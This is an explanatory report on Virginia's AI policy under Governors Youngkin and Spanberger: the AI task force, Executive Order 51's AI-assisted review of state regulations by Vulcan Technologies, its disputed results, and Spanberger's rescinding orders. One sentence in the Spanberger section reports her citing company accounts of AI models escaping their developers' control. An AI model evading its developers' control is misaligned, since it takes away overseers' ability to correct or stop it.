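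Judging by the members' listed affiliations, no member represented a labor union, civil rights group or consumer organization, and none taught in a public school. The task force could explain how schools or agencies might use AI, but it was less able to speak for workers whose jobs AI might replace or people whom automated decisions might harm. Large AI developers and data center operators were not represented either, which reduced the risk that companies would write their own rules. The task force called itself bipartisan but wrote that every member "shares Governor Youngkin's vision" for AI, so it was not an independent check on his policy.

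### The strategy report of January 2026

The task force published its strategy on 14 January 2026, too late for Youngkin to act on most of it. For schools, the task force gave priority to reading, mathematics and reasoning, arguing that students need these skills to use AI well. It also recommended AI courses for students and teachers, including practice in recognizing false information, and said school divisions should write their own AI policies with state help. The legislature made those policies mandatory a few months later.

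The task force wanted every working-age Virginian to receive at least basic AI training by 2030. The state already offered free Google courses through a jobs website. The proposed measures of success count training programs, participants and participating employers, but not how many people found or kept a job as a result.

On energy, the task force recommended building data centers near power supplies, using AI to run the grid more efficiently, and speeding up approval of new power plants and transmission lines. It also wanted enough new generation to keep residents' electricity costs from rising. It acknowledged that AI's precise effect on electricity demand was still unknown, although Youngkin had ordered a study of it in 2023.

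The task force argued that existing rules on civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and other matters already cover most harms from AI. It said legislators should identify a gap before passing a new law, write the law narrowly, and regulate only when other approaches are "demonstrably insufficient". This was consistent with Youngkin's 2025 veto of a bill on high-risk AI. The task force cited Europe as proof that early regulation drives away investment, but gave no figures. Its case is stronger on start-ups, which are less able than large firms to afford compliance.

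The task force supported telling people whether and how AI contributed to a decision about them. Its argument depends on this disclosure, because people can hardly use civil rights law to challenge a decision if they do not know that software was involved.

The task force wanted government agencies to use more AI, reuse tools that VITA had already approved, and update the approval process. It also wrote that Executive Order 30 "ensures that a human being reviews any AI outputs". This was an overstatement, since the IT standards required such review only in the most important processes. The task force also didn't mention JLARC's recent finding that some agencies were not registering their AI.

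### Spanberger's task force

Spanberger created her own AI task force, supported by a policy planning unit, on 18 September 2026. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026) defines the task force's purpose as responding to "the risks being foisted on Virginians by AI technology companies". She accused companies of using sensitive data, including children's, without permission, and warned of lost jobs. She also cited companies' own reports of foreign actors seeking biological weapons and of AI models that had escaped their developers' control.

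The two task forces share some concerns, including jobs and child safety, but disagree about how far to trust companies. Youngkin's advisers thought firms already had commercial reasons to make AI safe, and that new regulation was the larger danger to Virginia's economy. Spanberger wrote that companies had rushed ahead because the federal government had not required responsible development, and that states "must do more" without such a requirement. Timing may explain part of the difference, since she noted that by September prominent industry leaders and companies were themselves asking for regulation that would slow development.

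Spanberger's order is also tougher on data centers. Youngkin's task force wanted to find sites for them and speed up the power projects they need. Spanberger wants their owners to disclose local effects, pay their share of grid costs and support clean energy, although her order "stops short of a moratorium" (Beyer, 2026, *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers 'accountable'*). Both governors' plans aim to protect households from higher electricity bills.

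Like Youngkin's, Spanberger's order does not give her the power to regulate AI developers. Days after signing it, she wrote to congressional leaders asking for national rules and said that some things "have to happen on a national level", according to *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026). On 23 October she used her authority over state agencies to order a statewide plan for preventing and responding to AI-related cyberattacks, as announced in the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026).

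## The 2025 order using AI to review state regulations

Youngkin vetoed a bill to regulate AI less than four months before he ordered agencies to use AI to review their own regulations. House Bill 2094 would have made developers disclose the risks and limits of AI used in important decisions about jobs, education, health care, and financial and legal services, according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (2025). Youngkin's veto message of 24 March 2025, quoted in Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), objected to "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework". He supported some governance of AI but pointed to the executive branch's existing safeguards and oversight, as Reed Smith's *Veto means no new AI regulation* noted. Those safeguards came from Executive Order 30. Its standards applied to state agencies and their contractors,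 as the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted, but not to a bank or employer using AI for its own purposes.

### The 25% target

In 2022 Youngkin told agencies to cut a quarter of the regulations that no federal or state statute required. His Executive Order 19 then created the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) to oversee the work and applied the target to individual "requirements". ORM's *End of Administration Report* (2026) defines a requirement as any statement that a regulated person or business "shall" or "must" do something, or must not do it. Agencies counted 335,511 of them. For guidance documents, which explain regulations and should not impose new duties, ORM counted words instead.

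Agencies could get credit for weakening a requirement without removing it. When the state cut cosmetologists' mandatory training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, ORM multiplied the number of requirements involved by 0.33 and counted the result as a reduction. Agencies could also drop outside technical documents that their regulations had made binding. This removed more than 57,000 requirements over Youngkin's term, nearly half the final total, although agencies had already stopped enforcing many of the documents.

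The housing department, which had almost half of all the requirements, used a different method. It judged 98.5% of its requirements critical to public health, safety and welfare, so it could not delete a quarter of them. Instead, it estimated that Virginia's building code made a typical new house $24,102 cheaper to build. It divided that saving by $93,870, a national estimate of what all regulation adds to the price of a new home, and reported a 25.7% reduction.

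The $24,102 comes from comparing Virginia's code with the national model code, not with Virginia's previous code. The largest item, $9,387, is the cost of sprinkler systems, which the model code requires in new houses and Virginia's does not. Virginia may have had some of these exemptions before Youngkin took office, so the estimate does not show how much his changes saved.

By July 2025 agencies had cut 26.8% of requirements and 47.9% of the words in guidance documents, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). The administration also claimed savings of more than $1.2 billion a year. Youngkin's spokesman told Creitz (2025) that each agency calculated its own share using a state manual (*Youngkin unleashes cutting-edge AI technology*). About $700 million came from the housing changes, according to Reason's *Virginia Is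 Using AI To Identify Illegal and Redundant Regulations*, which is equivalent to about 29,000 new houses a year at $24,102 saved per house. More than half of the claimed savings therefore seems to depend on the comparison with the model code.

ORM's director, Reeve Bull, said at a July 2025 conference that the office had reached these totals without AI, according to the conference summary in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025). Youngkin then raised the target to 35%.

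### What Executive Order 51 required

Youngkin announced Executive Order 51 on 11 July 2025. The review had five steps:

1. An AI tool scanned all regulations and guidance documents issued by executive branch agencies.
2. The tool flagged conflicts with statutes, duplication and wordy passages. It also compared Virginia's rules with those of other states.
3. ORM sent agencies reports based on the results.
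4. Agencies had four weeks to report what they planned to change, according to The Center Square's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*.
5. Agency staff decided which changes to pursue.

The four-week deadline was only for a plan. To repeal or change most regulations, a Virginia agency has to publish a notice and take public comments, and the governor's administration reviews the proposal. An agency also cannot remove a requirement that a statute imposes. Bull said in Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025) that there would "absolutely still be a human in the loop".

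The order also changed the reviews that state law already required agencies to do every four years. For any review after 31 December 2025, agencies had to use AI as well as human judgment, according to Government Technology's *Virginia to Use Agentic AI to Power Review of Regulations* (2025). They had to check whether each regulation had a basis in statute, whether it duplicated or conflicted with other law, how neighboring states handled the same subject, and whether it could be shorter. Youngkin left office 17 days after that date, so this requirement depended almost entirely on his successor.

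### A hypothetical fine

ORM does not seem to have published a real case in which the tool flagged a regulation and an agency then changed it. In Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia's AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025), Tanner Jones, the contractor's chief executive, gave the illustration of an agency that charges a $300 fine when the statute sets it at $200.

The tool would compare the board's regulation with the statute it cites. Bull's *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* describes sorting requirements into those a statute mandates, those left to an agency's discretion, and those that may lack legal authority. The $300 fine would probably go in the last group. The board would have four weeks to respond to ORM's report.

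A staff member would then have to check whether another law allowed the higher fine, because Virginia's regulations often cite their legal authority incompletely. They may omit state budget provisions, for example, and they rarely cite federal law. ORM found that searching all of Virginia and federal law to fill the gaps was slow and "prone to producing false positives".

If no other law allowed $300, the board would have to lower the fine. If the statute let the board choose the amount, the tool could show what other states charged, but the board could keep its fine. Lowering an unlawful fine would help the people who pay it but would add little to the state's count of cuts, because the requirement to pay would remain.

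### Vulcan Technologies

ORM hired Vulcan Technologies, a start-up with three founders, for a three-month pilot costing $150,000. Reason dated the contract to April 2025 and reported that the work ran from 1 May to 1 August. Jones told Route Fifty that the contract came in May, a month after Vulcan was incorporated, and that it had underbid the consulting firm Deloitte by a "factor of 10". By either account, Vulcan started work well before Youngkin signed the order.

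Vulcan marketed the order as a commercial victory. Its launch post on the *Vulcan Technologies* page of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that backed it, was titled "Virginia Required Our Product by Law". This was an exaggeration, since an executive order is not a statute. It is unclear whether Vulcan did any more paid work for the state after the pilot.

Jones had been a fellow at the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, according to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025). He told VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state" and help elected officials carry out their plans. He described the tool to Reason as "neutral", like an administrative lawyer who finds the law behind each regulation. The task was not neutral, however, because ORM wanted to find possible cuts, not places where a regulation protected people too little. Jones's politics do not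 show that the tool gave biased answers.

The tool is called Justinian, after the Byzantine emperor who rewrote Roman law. Vulcan put federal law and Virginia's regulations, statutes and court decisions into a database, then divided the regulations into separate provisions. Thousands of AI agents, programs that each work through a task, compared the provisions with the law and drafted possible changes. Another program looked for new laws and amendments to keep the database current.

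ORM also tested AI for estimating the costs and benefits of regulations. Bull wrote that a rough estimate took about 20 seconds and one using studies found on the web took 15 to 20 minutes. If the AI could not find a source for a number, it made an "educated guess" and disclosed this. Officials could use the estimates to make a "heat map" of regulations with high costs and low benefits.

### How agentic was it?

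The tool fits the usual meaning of agentic AI in one respect, because it did research in several steps without a person directing each one. But Vulcan described a fairly fixed sequence, from collecting the law to drafting changes, and it is unclear how much the agents decided on their own. In practice, they did legal research very quickly but had no power to change a regulation.

### The state's own approval process

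It is also unclear whether the pilot went through the approval process that Youngkin had imposed on other agencies. ORM wrote that it launched the pilot under Executive Order 30, but its final report does not mention an entry in VITA's AI registry or approval by the chief information officer. Youngkin's spokesman told Creitz that Executive Order 30 required people to make the final decisions, which is only one of the order's safeguards.

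The pilot may have fallen under the exemption for internal uses still in development, since the documents Vulcan scanned were mostly public. If it did not, ORM should have compared the tool with alternatives and obtained approval before using it. ORM was responsible for the AI policy standards, so it could easily have explained how the pilot met them.

### Results by January 2026

ORM published its final figures on 16 January 2026, the day before Youngkin left office.

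| Measure | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements cut | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Words cut from guidance documents | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Claimed savings per year | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

The state passed its 35% target, but ORM did not distinguish between cuts that came from the AI review and cuts that agencies would have made anyway. Some were probably already in progress, since Youngkin said on 8 July, three days before the order, that the state was on track for 33%. The housing and transportation departments accounted for about 77% of all the cuts over his term, and ORM did not attribute any of their largest changes to AI.

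The pilot had only a small effect on guidance documents before Youngkin left office. The tool suggested shortening most of them by 10% to 50%. Agencies had begun to make some of these changes, but many told the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) that they did not have time to make more. Almost all of the 49.7% reduction came from deleting whole documents. Eleven agencies removed everything they had posted on the state's regulatory website, usually because the material did not meet the legal definition of guidance, according to the office's *ORM Regulatory Modernization Highlights* (2025).

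The governor's office had also said AI would help the "handful" of agencies struggling to reach the 25% target. In January 2026, 20 of the 66 agencies were still below that target for regulations. The Department of Health, which had more than 14,000 requirements, had cut 0.8% of them.

ORM called the pilot "highly successful" and wrote that this success led Youngkin to issue the order. By Reason's dates, however, the pilot had three weeks left when he signed it. ORM did not report how many conflicts with statute the tool found, how many of them agency staff confirmed, how often the tool was wrong, or which regulations agencies changed because of it.

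No independent evaluation of the pilot seems to exist. In September 2025, VPM News contacted environmental and housing groups, several Democratic lawmakers and a member of a state commission on administrative law, and all of them indicated they were not following the deregulation effort.

### What Spanberger did with the pilot

Spanberger ended Youngkin's program on 30 June 2026 with her Executive Order 17, which took effect the next day. It rescinded Executive Order 51 and the 2022 orders behind the 25% target, including the one that created ORM. It also withdrew ORM's counting rules and all guidance on the "AI Regulatory Reduction Pilot".

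The new order keeps the four-year reviews but does not require AI. Agencies must consider whether a regulation is still needed and whether it overlaps or conflicts with other law, and the attorney general's office must check that the agency had the authority to issue it. Youngkin wanted AI to help answer these questions, among others. The new order does not forbid agencies from using AI for them, and it does not reverse regulatory changes that agencies had already completed.

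Spanberger also kept the aim of limiting regulation. Her order calls for the "least possible intrusion" into citizens' lives, and on her first day in office she told agencies to look for ways to reduce families' living expenses, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Signs Day One Executive Orders to Make Virginia More Affordable* (2026). She dropped the numerical target and the requirement to use AI, but did not explain why in Executive Order 17.

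In September 2026, Spanberger's Executive Order 22 also rescinded Youngkin's two earlier AI actions, Executive Directive 5 and Executive Order 30, but left some of the latter's standards in force until the state replaces them, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026).

### Speed and unauthorized rules

Supporters' most practical argument was that AI would speed up the review. Virginia had about 24 million words of guidance documents in addition to its regulations, and staff had spent three years reviewing them largely by hand. Bull argued that AI could do in hours what might take a person months or years, and that checking its work was much faster than starting from scratch. In *Virginia Unleashes AI to Eliminate Unnecessary Government Regulations*, Steidler wrote that other states and the federal government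 should adopt similar programs.

The pilot supports only part of this argument. The tool produced suggestions quickly, but many agencies ran out of time to act on them. Faster research is less useful if the staff who must check it and make the changes are already busy.

The other main argument was that AI could find regulations that exceeded the law. This is the strongest reason for such a review. If an agency charges more than a statute allows, correcting the charge protects the people who pay it and the legislature's authority. The argument is weaker for discretionary requirements, the only kind in ORM's count. Legislators often leave details to agencies because they want experts to settle them, so a requirement can be lawful and useful even if no statute spells it out.

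### Machine error

At the July 2025 conference, Bull acknowledged that AI tools sometimes struggle with formal legal text and with imprecise words such as "may". Errors could expose a new regulation to a legal challenge. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argued that AI-written federal regulations could be especially likely to overlook important matters or give implausible explanations, either of which can lead a court to strike them down.

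ORM replied that AI only made recommendations and that agency staff made the decisions. This is a safeguard, especially when a change also has to go through public comment. But it depends on having enough staff with the time and expertise to catch mistakes, and Bull told VPM News that teams using AI "can be much smaller". Cary Coglianese, who directs a program on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told VPM News that governments should test several models and keep monitoring their performance. ORM did not publish any such tests.

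### Lost protections

Comparing states could also lead Virginia to weaken useful rules. Bull gave the example of a state that requires 800 hours of training for barbers and cosmetologists, while Virginia requires 1,000.

At the July 2025 conference, Michael Mandel, chief economist of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, doubted that comparative data alone could determine how strict a regulation should be and said people had to set that standard. Bull responded that if less strict states had no complaints or evidence of harm, stricter ones had enough reason to review their own requirements. He agreed that policymakers should make the final decision. His test is still weak because a lack of complaints may mean either that the lower standard is safe or that nobody has recorded the harm. AI estimates of costs and benefits have the same problem, since the cost of a sprinkler is easier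 to find than the value of preventing a fire.

### Counting cuts instead of effects

Coglianese also warned that headline numbers can exaggerate deregulation, because a government might cut 25% or 35% of its regulatory text by removing only rules that "nobody reads anymore". Virginia's count is open to this criticism because it includes requirements in documents that agencies no longer enforced.

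ORM had anticipated part of the problem by counting requirements instead of pages, giving only partial credit for weaker rules, and asking agencies to estimate savings. These methods are better than a page count, but agencies still estimate the savings used to measure their own performance. Philip Agee, a construction professor at Virginia Tech, told VPM News that the state needed to study what happened in buildings after it changed the rules. He said governments tend to make such changes and then never "go back and look systematically" at the results.
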